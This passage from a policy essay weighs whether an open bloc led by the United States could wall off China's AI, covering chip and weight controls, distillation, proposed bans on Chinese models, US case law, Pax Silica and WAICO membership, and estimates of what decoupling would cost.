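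Qian's resellers are good evidence for this view, but the argument doesn't distinguish published models from those whose weights are secret. Caixin Global's examples of models that can't be recalled are DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, whose Chinese developers chose to publish them. American laboratories keep the weights of their best models secret, and what leaks is mostly outputs. A rival can get these only after a model goes on sale, and learns less from them than it would from the weights. Distillation also leaves more evidence than Caixin Global suggests, at least on the servers of the company whose model is being copied, which is how Anthropic could count the exchanges.

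People who want stricter controls, such as Amodei, can accept that software leaks and still try to slow the leaks. They can also argue that chip controls still work after the software has leaked. Suppose a rival stole the weights of a system that could do AI research but had only a fifth as many chips. It could run only a fifth as many copies, so its research would be slower for as long as the shortage lasted, though by less than a factor of five if Graylin is right about the diminishing returns to compute.

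The table gives a rough judgement of each layer. The dates depend heavily on China's progress with lithography, which outsiders cannot observe well.

| Layer | How far a bloc could close it | How long that might last |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Almost completely, while a few allied companies make the best ones | Until about 2030, if China's EUV project succeeds by the later of its two dates |
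| Finished chips | Enough to keep the rival short of them | A few years beyond that, while Chinese factories expand |
| Rented compute | Mostly, if providers have to find out who their customers are | Until the rival can supply its own data centres abroad |
| Weights | Well enough against criminals, but perhaps not against a determined state | Until the first successful theft |
| Outputs | Poorly for a model on public sale, and almost completely for one that stays in the laboratory | Months after each release |
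| Ideas and know-how | Hardly at all for published work, and partly for secrets | Until someone who knows the secret leaves |

ChinaTalk estimates that stopping every form of copying would give the bloc a one-time gain of about seven months. A chip shortage helps more because it slows the rival continuously, including during a takeoff. This supports Amodei's argument about timing if a takeoff begins before about 2030, while the lithography bottleneck still holds. After that, outward controls might delay a Chinese takeoff by only a few months.

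American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation during 2026. If copying matters as much as ChinaTalk thinks, China's lag on unpublished tests should therefore grow well beyond seven months by late 2027. If the defences hold and the lag does not grow, Chinese laboratories were relying mainly on their own work and on published research, and stricter checks on users would gain the bloc very little. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on chips made in China without EUV machines, hardware controls, the strongest part of the barrier, would have failed earlier than either García-Herrero or Amodei expects.

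## Whether an open society can shut out a rival's AI and stay open

Unlike outward controls, inward controls mainly restrict a country's own people, and many American companies want to use Chinese models. By late 2026, the US government had banned one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from its civilian computer systems, but private companies could still use any Chinese model.

### How far American companies rely on Chinese models

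Most of the figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter, which counts the tokens each model processes. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz covered 100 trillion tokens from customers around the world. It found that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13% of weekly use over the previous year, up from little more than 1% in late 2024. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that the Chinese share of tokens used by American companies rose from about 11% before February 2026 to more than 30% a week, with a peak of 46%. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter as a whole were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

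These shares probably overstate how much American business depends on Chinese AI. OpenRouter suits developers who shop around, while a large company is more likely to buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers also tend to use cheap models for high-volume work. According to AI Central, the leading Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less per token than their American equivalents. At an 80% discount, Chinese models that handled 30% of the tokens would account for only about 8% of the spending.

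But OpenRouter cannot count what companies do with weights they have downloaded. Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, give a rough idea. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of the site's downloads over a year, slightly more than American developers' models. However, those downloads came from all over the world, and a download does not show that anyone used the model.

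Individual companies provide firmer evidence. Besides Airbnb and Cursor, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) names the search company Perplexity, the legal services firm Harvey and the delivery company DoorDash. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the June order against Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed federal regulations.

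### From office phones to a general ban

The mildest restriction bans an AI app from government devices. In February 2025, Virginia became the third state to ban DeepSeek this way. A government can easily enforce such a ban because it owns the phones and can block the app. But Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Virginia also forbade anyone to use DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks. This extended the restriction to visitors, although they could switch to mobile data.

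Bans on an app do not cover other companies' products built from the same model weights. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers only the DeepSeek application and successors from the same owner. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a broader order in 2026 that bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any third-party product "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

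Enforcing the DHS order depends on suppliers knowing what is in their own software. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many federal contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, including of their subcontractors, and report anything they find within three business days. Some models will be hard to classify because they combine American and Chinese work. In 2025, DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model. A supplier several steps down the chain might know only that it was using Llama.

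The next option is to keep a rival's models out of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A regulator could require each operator to list every model in its systems, and could then inspect a sample. This would be a lot of work, but the operators are known and many already answer to a regulator. The danger of hidden triggers justifies more caution here than in a holiday-booking app. The Little Tech Association, a group of American start-ups that opposes a general ban, accepts tougher federal requirements for government systems and critical infrastructure. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), it argues that running or adapting public weights on American servers should not by itself be enough to impose those requirements.

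Washington could also put developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That seems too strong, because the list restricts exports to a company, and an American who downloads a free file isn't exporting anything. Commerce listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and American companies were still considering its cheap models in the summer of 2026. A listing could still deter cautious companies, and would make it harder for the developer to buy American technology.

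Supply-chain rules would be more direct. In 2024, the Commerce Department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating existing copies. It did not punish people who kept using the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban worked on them too. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so a similar rule for AI would have to apply to the American companies that host and distribute the weights.

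As an alternative to a ban, MacCarthy proposes requiring cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model has passed American safety tests before they host it. A government could also use these companies to enforce a ban, which would be most effective against the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a rack of expensive processors, so a few dozen hosts probably account for most of its American use. A ban would be less effective against small versions of Qwen, which run on a laptop, because anyone can rename the file and pass it on.

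To close the remaining gaps, the government would have to do things that open societies normally avoid. An American could send requests to a model hosted abroad, and only network-level filtering would stop that. Finding a renamed model on a private computer would require a search warrant. Investigators can compare a suspicious model's weights with the original's if they have both, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can hide the weights. The comparison also wouldn't identify a model that had only been trained on a Chinese model's answers.

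### What Washington considered and what it did

In 2025, the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese models, including Entity List designations, supply-chain rules, a security advisory, and an executive order that would have let companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all of them, according to Axios. By the time Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some of those officials, including Sriram Krishnan, had left, and support for a ban was growing again.

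The administration soon narrowed its complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model but defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies whose conduct amounted to theft. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* cites anonymous Politico sources who said that senior officials had discussed the issue but not seriously considered an outright ban.

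In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. By its own terms, the framework does not restrict open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the treatment of Chinese models as far from resolved. In September, three security agencies issued an advisory linking six Chinese companies to distillation campaigns. By November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

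Of these steps, only the DeepSeek order excludes anything. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued it on 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as 26 June. The department published it only on 20 October, so it had been in force for about three months or more before most contractors could have read it. It binds private systems only through federal contracts, under rules published on GovInfo.

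### Who objected

Through the Little Tech Association, 179 start-ups wrote to the White House on 22 July. They said that losing Chinese open-weight models would be a "tax on intelligence", raising their costs while foreign competitors kept using the same models. Suhail Doshi, one of the group's members, predicted that hundreds of companies would shut down immediately. The start-ups also argued that weights cross borders at almost no cost, so the government should concentrate on rules it could enforce.

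Doshi's prediction is probably exaggerated. A company that reaches Kimi through a marketplace can usually switch to another model after some testing, though at a higher price. The association also cites a survey in which nearly half of responding founders with links to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator ran most of their operations on open-weight models. Exame notes that no one has independently verified the survey, and the figure includes open models from other countries. The enforcement argument is stronger, although it applies less to the largest models.

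Two days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, including Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The letter argues that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let outside researchers find and fix flaws. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It doesn't mention China, and a company could support everything in it and still want to replace Chinese open models with American ones.

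Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and the start-ups want cheap AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, and an anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed banning open-source models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that his company believed in access, but Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) notes that he did not directly oppose a ban.

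Chinese commentators attributed the reported US push for a ban to fear of competition. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), the analyst Ma Jihua called American companies' use of Chinese models a natural market choice and doubted that Washington could enforce restrictions. He may be right about both, but Chinese companies are not as free to choose American models.

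### China's exclusion of American models

MacCarthy writes that China has approved no American model for use in the country. American companies also officially refuse Chinese customers, so both sides maintain the barrier. But Chinese authorities have tolerated the proxies that researchers and engineers use to reach American models. This suits Beijing, because the general public gets approved assistants while specialists can still study and use the best foreign ones.

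That tolerance may be ending. MacCarthy reports that the authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's products, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. In its warning about grey-market services, China's Ministry of State Security cited poor encryption and sellers who secretly substitute a different model. TechRadar notes that these concerns resemble those American agencies raised about DeepSeek. Qian's findings about resellers suggest that some of the Chinese warnings are well founded, though a government with a real security reason for a ban can also welcome its political effects.

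### What the Great Firewall shows

The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign internet traffic, is the best evidence that a firewall can help preserve a political system. It blocks Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and many foreign newspapers, while Chinese companies provide censored substitutes for most of what people want. The Communist Party has kept power through more than two decades of mass internet use. But the economy also grew rapidly in that period and the Party had a large police force, so its survival alone does not show how much the firewall contributed.

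Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of access to the uncensored internet in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Starting in late 2015, they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave many of them free software to get past China's firewall. Nearly half of those students never activated it, and almost none of the rest used it to read blocked foreign news.

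The researchers also encouraged some students to visit blocked news sites, using newsletters and paid quizzes over about four months. These students kept reading after the encouragement stopped. They learned about censored events, trusted their government less, and became more pessimistic about China's economy. More of them planned to leave the country. They told their roommates some of what they had learned, but not enough to spread it widely. Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained free access.

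Suddenly blocking a popular service can give people more access to censored information. On 29 September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland had been using for ordinary photographs. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that many users got software to return to Instagram, which also let them reach everything else the firewall blocked. People who had shown little interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics, and followed Chinese dissidents.

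The two studies are consistent. The firewall works well when people do not miss what it blocks, but much less well when it blocks something they use every day.

### Whether the same method would work in a freer country

In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that inconvenience does more than fear to keep most Chinese people away from blocked material. Chinese police have fined some people for using circumvention software, and courts have imprisoned people who sold it, but the Great Firewall does not rely mainly on punishing readers. An American government could not imprison people for reading, but a democracy can also create inconvenience. If app stores stopped offering DeepSeek and American clouds stopped hosting Kimi, most people would use something else, and nobody would need to punish the rest.

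But many Americans would notice the loss. Most of the Beijing students had never developed a habit of reading foreign news, whereas thousands of American programmers already use Chinese models and know how to find them elsewhere. In that respect they are more like the Instagram users. In January 2025, the threat of a US ban on Chinese-owned TikTok led hundreds of thousands of Americans to join Xiaohongshu, an app designed mainly for people in China and subject to Chinese censorship.

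Companies are easier to influence than individuals. A bank or hospital has auditors, insurers and customers who would object to an illegal model, so even if hobbyists ignored a rule, it could reduce business use greatly, which would be enough to limit dependence. A gradual approach would also avoid the shock that drove the Instagram users to circumvention software, as long as good substitutes existed. American open-weight models now include Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but in July Axios still judged powerful American alternatives limited.

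It is less clear that an open society needs this protection for its political system. China blocks foreign news because exposure can weaken support for the government, as the experiment in Beijing confirmed. A democracy already lets its citizens read Chinese state newspapers, but few do. The Beijing students had to choose to visit a foreign news site, but with AI, someone who asks a homework tutor about Taiwan may get a Chinese model's answer without knowing it. A label on the product might be enough to prevent that.

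### What the American Constitution allows

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law restricting foreign political mail. The law told the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that it judged to be "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court ruled for him without dissent because having to ask the government for the material would deter many people from receiving it. The decision rested on the reader's rights, so it did not matter whether a publisher in Beijing had any rights under the American Constitution.

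In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Court assumed that the law affected free speech. Because the law did not target particular opinions, the Court applied a moderately demanding test, which asks whether a law serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. It held that the risk of the Chinese government collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users was enough to justify the law. The US government had also argued that China could covertly manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not rely on that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this because he thought that what one person calls covert manipulation another might call "editorial discretion".

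The two decisions suggest that a ban on DeepSeek's own app could survive a court challenge. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, which is similar to what the government feared TikTok might do with user data. The same reasoning does not cover DeepSeek's weights running on a computer in Ohio, because they send nothing to China. To ban those, the government would need a different reason, such as insecure code or hidden triggers, and courts would probably want evidence that the danger was real. If the government said openly that it was banning Chinese models because they spread Communist Party views, the ban would be much closer to the law struck down in *Lamont*.

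Courts have not settled how much protection model weights or a model's answers deserve, so these are informed guesses. MacCarthy cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who lists an emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the possible routes to a ban. A president who took that route without Congress would face a further obstacle, because the law exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's first restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason.

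Milder measures are more likely to survive a legal challenge. A government has wide freedom to choose its own software and set conditions for its suppliers. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government label foreign films "political propaganda" because Americans could still see them. A rule requiring companies to name the models they use would also have a good chance of being upheld, especially if the notice were factual.

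### Whether a wall would copy what it defends against

The most serious objection is that an open society would be adopting its rival's method. A government that decides which foreign AI its citizens may use gains a new power over information, which a later government could use for worse purposes. Lukianoff and Thierer, two American critics of AI regulation, make a related argument about domestic laws. They fear that the United States will copy part of China's system by pressing its own developers to build timid, sanitised models. A ban on foreign AI would create the same kind of pressure if it required officials to judge models' political answers.

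Supporters of a ban can reply that they would be regulating a product. Americans could still read the *People's Daily*, quote a Chinese model's answers, and argue that Xi Jinping is right about Taiwan. Similarly, banning an unsafe foreign car does not restrict where people may travel. This reply is convincing when the rule identifies a testable defect, applies the same standard to domestic products, and lets the foreign company back in once it fixes the problem.

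South Korea has come close to shutting out a rival's AI while staying open. In February 2025, several ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The privacy regulator also had the app withdrawn from Korean app stores after finding problems with how it handled personal data, so the regulator never had to decide whether DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen were acceptable. People who already had the app could keep using it, and new downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

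The American order fits the description less well. CyberScoop points out that some of Mullin's privacy concerns would apply to American models too. His main stated reason was that data could reach servers in China, but the order also covers products built on DeepSeek that may never contact those servers. An agency is entitled to be cautious with its own computers. But if Congress extended the same rule to private companies, this mismatch would suggest that the real objection was to the model's country of origin.

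It may sometimes be legitimate to reject an AI supplier because of who could put pressure on it. Nobody can test for every hidden trigger, and Beijing has more power over a Chinese developer than over a French one. Those are reasonable grounds for excluding a supplier from an electricity grid. But when a novelist wants help with a plot, the possible harm is small, and the government would be interfering with someone's writing. An open society can therefore exclude a rival's AI from government and critical infrastructure, and from online services that send data abroad, without becoming much less open. Banning private use of downloaded weights would restrict freedom more and improve security less.

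A trial could show how much of a ban on Chinese models the government can enforce. Researchers could build 100 ordinary products, half of them on disguised Chinese models, and ask inspectors to identify that half, first without access to the code and then with it. If inspectors needed the code in most cases, enforcing a general ban would require routine searches of private companies' software. A court challenge to a ban on locally run model weights would show whether security evidence can justify such a ban when no data leaves the country.

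The fear of imitation is harder to test in advance, but the first few years of any ban would provide evidence. If the list of excluded products grew only when testers published new flaws, and sometimes shrank, the government would be treating AI like other products. The critics would be right if officials began to cite models' opinions as a reason for exclusion, or told internet providers to block foreign hosts.

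## How large each bloc would be and what separation would cost it

The United States can restrict its own companies and citizens, but it produces only about a quarter of the world's output. By Davidson's reasoning, a bloc must start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. An open bloc's strength would therefore depend on which other countries joined and what they had to give up.

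### The two coalitions

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to an open AI bloc. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with seven signatories, according to AI Central. Members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the physical supplies that AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. They now include 26 countries and the European Union, with Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among them. Canada and Taiwan are only observers.

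China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A month later it had 38 signatories (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and all five Central Asian states. No G7 or EU country was among the founders (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). WAICO works on rules, standards and training. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years (Qi and Yin, 2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*).

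Neither coalition is a closed bloc yet. WAICO members can still buy American chips, and Pax Silica members can still use Chinese models. Pax Silica deals with supplies and WAICO with rules, so a country can join both, though only Kazakhstan has. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

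Other countries hedge differently. In February 2026, Indonesia signed a trade agreement with the United States that covered critical minerals, and in July it helped found WAICO. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian countries that have signed the Pax Silica declaration. Asia Society says the region sees Pax Silica as an American bid for influence against China, with no enforceable economic terms.

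### The letter telling countries to choose

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries and regions that had signed a separate American statement on AI cooperation in June. In the draft, which The Jerusalem Post quotes, officials wrote that nobody could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways".

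Public evidence suggests that the letter remained a draft at least into September. Азаттык Азия's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Central Asian service, reported on 7 September that it had not been sent. Three days later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. However, according to Caixin Global's summary of a commentary, Singapore had received a letter by August, after the United States assured it in May that it would not have to choose. No other account confirms this, and the commentary may have mistaken the leaked draft for a delivered letter.

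Азаттык Азия cites a local report that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan had joined two "mutually exclusive" initiatives.

Kazakhstan gave no public answer and stayed in both groups. Four days after the Reuters report, its academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to build an AI platform for researchers. President Tokayev later told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", though he may not have been replying to the draft. Uzbekistan, which belongs only to WAICO, was more direct. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, China had much cheaper open models, and his country wanted both, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development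 falling flat* (2026).

Washington asked for less in November, when ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed on what kinds of technology and infrastructure to protect from hostile control and resolved to set up working groups, but did not mention China or ask anyone to leave WAICO. The signatories included India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE, but not Kazakhstan or any EU country.

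### How much each bloc would have

The table shows the total 2025 output of three possible open blocs and of WAICO's main members, in trillions of dollars at market exchange rates. The figures are International Monetary Fund estimates from October 2025. World output was about $117.2 trillion.

| Members | Arithmetic | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| All Pax Silica signatories, with the whole EU | US 30.6 + EU 21.1 + Japan 4.3 + India 4.1 + UK 4.0 + South Korea 1.9 + Australia 1.8 + 13 smaller members 4.6 = 72.4 | 62% |
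| The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration | US 30.6 + Japan 4.3 + India 4.1 + UK 4.0 + South Korea 1.9 + Australia 1.8 + Israel, Singapore, UAE and Qatar 2.0 = 48.7 | 42% |
| The United States and five close partners | US 30.6 + Japan 4.3 + UK 4.0 + South Korea 1.9 + Australia 1.8 + Israel 0.6 = 43.2 | 37% |
| Twelve members of WAICO | China 19.4 + Russia 2.5 + Brazil 2.3 + Indonesia 1.4 + Pakistan, Iran, Laos and the five Central Asian states 1.3 = 26.9 | 23% |

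China accounts for about 17%. WAICO's other 26 members, which include African and Latin American countries, would probably add a few percentage points at most.

The open bloc would have a majority of world output only if it included the EU. The full coalition would have 62%, which would fall to 58% without India or 44% without the EU. The 62% is generous because it includes France and Spain, which have not signed separately and are committed only if the EU's signature binds them.

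Market exchange rates also make the richer bloc look larger. Prices are lower in poorer countries, and after adjusting for this, the full coalition has only about half of world output, while China has about a fifth. The market figures better reflect what a country can buy abroad, such as chips, while the adjusted figures better reflect how much it can build at home. The adjusted figures would matter more in a takeoff that depended on factories and robots.

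Computing power is much more concentrated. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Any of the three open blocs would therefore have between 75% and 85%, depending on how much of the remaining tenth its other members hold. However, Epoch AI's data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and counted them by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would not appear in China's share.

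Taiwan has not signed, but it is the most important member for chip production. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, 2024) estimates that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI processors need, and South Korea had the other 31%. All three open blocs would thus have had 31% of this capacity without Taiwan and all of it with Taiwan. This has changed a little since then, as Taiwanese-owned production has started in Arizona and China's SMIC has made some fairly advanced chips.

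For chips of every kind, the same report put Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe together at about 53% of capacity, China at 24% and Taiwan at 18%. Азаттык Азия gives Taiwan about 60% of all chips, but that figure probably covers only chips made under contract for other companies. Taiwan already follows American export rules, so its factories would almost certainly supply an open bloc in peacetime. A war over the island could deprive both blocs of those factories.

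China's advantage is in raw materials. It produced 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, nearly 70% of the world total, compared with 51,000 tonnes in the United States. An open bloc could develop other mines, but it would also have to build refineries, and until it had both, Beijing could slow the bloc's takeoff by withholding supplies.

### What economists expected decoupling to cost

The main estimates of what technological decoupling would cost still come from two studies published before ChatGPT. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), by Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the IMF, models new barriers to high-tech trade between rival technology hubs. It counts three kinds of damage: lost trade, a shift of workers and money into less productive industries, and fewer ideas from foreign research. For many countries, the combined loss in the model is about 5% of output.

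*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, a 2022 paper by Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers for the World Trade Organization, models a more drastic break. Góes and Bekkers sorted countries into a Western and an Eastern bloc by how similar their foreign policies were, then raised the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade almost stopped. In their model, companies learn from the foreign goods they buy, so a country that imports less from advanced economies also innovates less.

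| Bloc | Range of losses across regions | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 1% to 8% | 4% |
| Eastern | 8% to 12% | 10.5% |

These are losses of real income by 2040, compared with a world that stayed connected. Poorer regions lose most because they have the most to learn from richer ones. When Góes and Bekkers removed the spread of ideas from the model, the losses became much smaller and more even across regions.

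Losing a member as large as the EU would hurt the open bloc's relative position far more than the rival's larger losses would help it, though a supporter of denial might welcome those losses. Suppose the full Pax Silica coalition lost 4% of its output and WAICO's main members lost 10.5%. The ratio of the coalition's output to theirs would rise from about 2.7 to 2.9. If the wall also drove the EU out of the coalition, the ratio would fall to about 2.0.

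Neither study forecasts the effects of an AI firewall. Góes and Bekkers modeled a halt to nearly all trade between the blocs, whereas an AI firewall would allow most trade in food, clothes and cars to continue. They also put India in the Eastern bloc, but India has since joined Pax Silica. For both reasons, their model probably overstates what an AI firewall would cost India and the West.

Other features could make the estimates too low. In trade models, buyers can usually switch to a somewhat worse or more expensive substitute, but a chip factory without a necessary material may have to stop production. Duplicating supply chains is also expensive. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that making each major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. Two large blocs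 would need less duplication than that, because each could divide the work among its members.

The biggest uncertainty is how ideas will spread between the blocs. If they arrive mainly inside imported machines, as in the WTO model, a trade barrier stops many of them. But anyone can download an open-weight AI model without importing goods, so a barrier to goods alone would block fewer ideas than the WTO model predicts. A barrier that also stopped AI models and research could block many more.

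As Davidson pointed out, very fast growth would soon make up for a temporary loss. An economy growing 3% a year takes about 21 months to make up a 5% loss. If output doubled every two years, it would take about eight weeks. But a firewall that lowered the growth rate itself would matter far more than either study suggests, because the loss would compound for as long as the takeoff lasted.

### Europe, India and the Gulf

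Europe depends on both the United States and China. The EU relies on foreign providers for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure, according to former European Central Bank head Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, cited by The Decoder. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise about €200 billion over several years, while four American companies could spend around $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone. Free Chinese models could help Europe avoid depending on American companies, but Beijing has begun to consider withholding the best ones.

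The commentary in Caixin Global argues that Europe is giving away its strongest source of leverage. In June 2026, the EU presented laws meant to reduce its dependence on foreign technology and also signed the Pax Silica declaration. Neither bloc can make advanced chips without European lithography, but that gives the EU leverage only if its members act together instead of leaving the decisions to the Netherlands. Europe could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for its cooperation on export controls. The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models is a good reason to seek that guarantee.

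India would lose less by shutting out Chinese AI. It banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, and it remains wary of Chinese technology. But it belongs to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, and its governments have long avoided formal alliances. India also cannot assume that the United States will treat it as a full partner. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have capped its imports of AI chips while exempting 18 closer allies. India is therefore spending public money on its own models and computing while it buys American technology. This approach is more compatible with joining a loose coalition than a bloc run from Washington.

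The Gulf states have cheap energy and a great deal of money, but they need American chips to turn these into AI. The UAE has chosen the American side when the reward was large and the Chinese product was easy to replace. Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42, the UAE's leading AI company, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. But in 2021 the UAE had suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of American demands concerning Huawei equipment.

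Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises "middle powers", countries with sizeable economies but no leading AI laboratory. In his essays, he argues that most of them cannot build frontier models and would waste money trying. He thinks they should secure access to the best systems, which are mostly American, and become good at using them. He also recommends that they supply something AI companies need, so that cutting these countries off would hurt the companies too.

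Kazakhstan shows how this can work for a country with almost no AI industry. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators received. Expelling it would therefore hurt the United States. Many countries have nothing comparable to offer, and a takeoff could weaken those that do if the leading country learned to make what they supply. Leicht's advice therefore works best before a takeoff, when a country can still trade what it has for lasting guarantees.

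### Whether forcing a choice adds members or loses them

Supporters of an ultimatum can argue that it would disrupt very little today, because only one country belongs to both coalitions. A source familiar with the American position told reporters that the small overlap showed most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's initiative. A clear rule might also reassure companies that share sensitive technology with partners. WAICO's growth has also slowed. It added nine members in the month after its founding, mostly before governments could have reacted to the leaked draft, but La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* still gave the total as 38 in November. The threat may have discouraged some countries from joining, or the most interested countries may have joined first.

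Chinese commentators expect the pressure to fail. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, told Qi and Yin that binary choices go against the interests of most economies and that Washington wants to split the world market with a "digital curtain". Beijing benefits from this argument because it has far fewer rich partners to lose. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, has no such interest but also told Азаттык Азия that the pressure could easily backfire. He doubts that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over Beijing on certain issues.

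The answer probably depends on what Washington asks countries to give up. Most governments would lose some training places and a seat at meetings if they left WAICO. They would lose much more if they gave up Chinese models and data centres. Caixin Global's commentary argues that a ban on Chinese models would hollow out Singapore's economy and still not work. In July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements worth over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia, including projects with Huawei and a data-centre complex of up to one gigawatt at Ekibastuz. If an American ultimatum threatened those deals, Washington would have to offer something of similar value.

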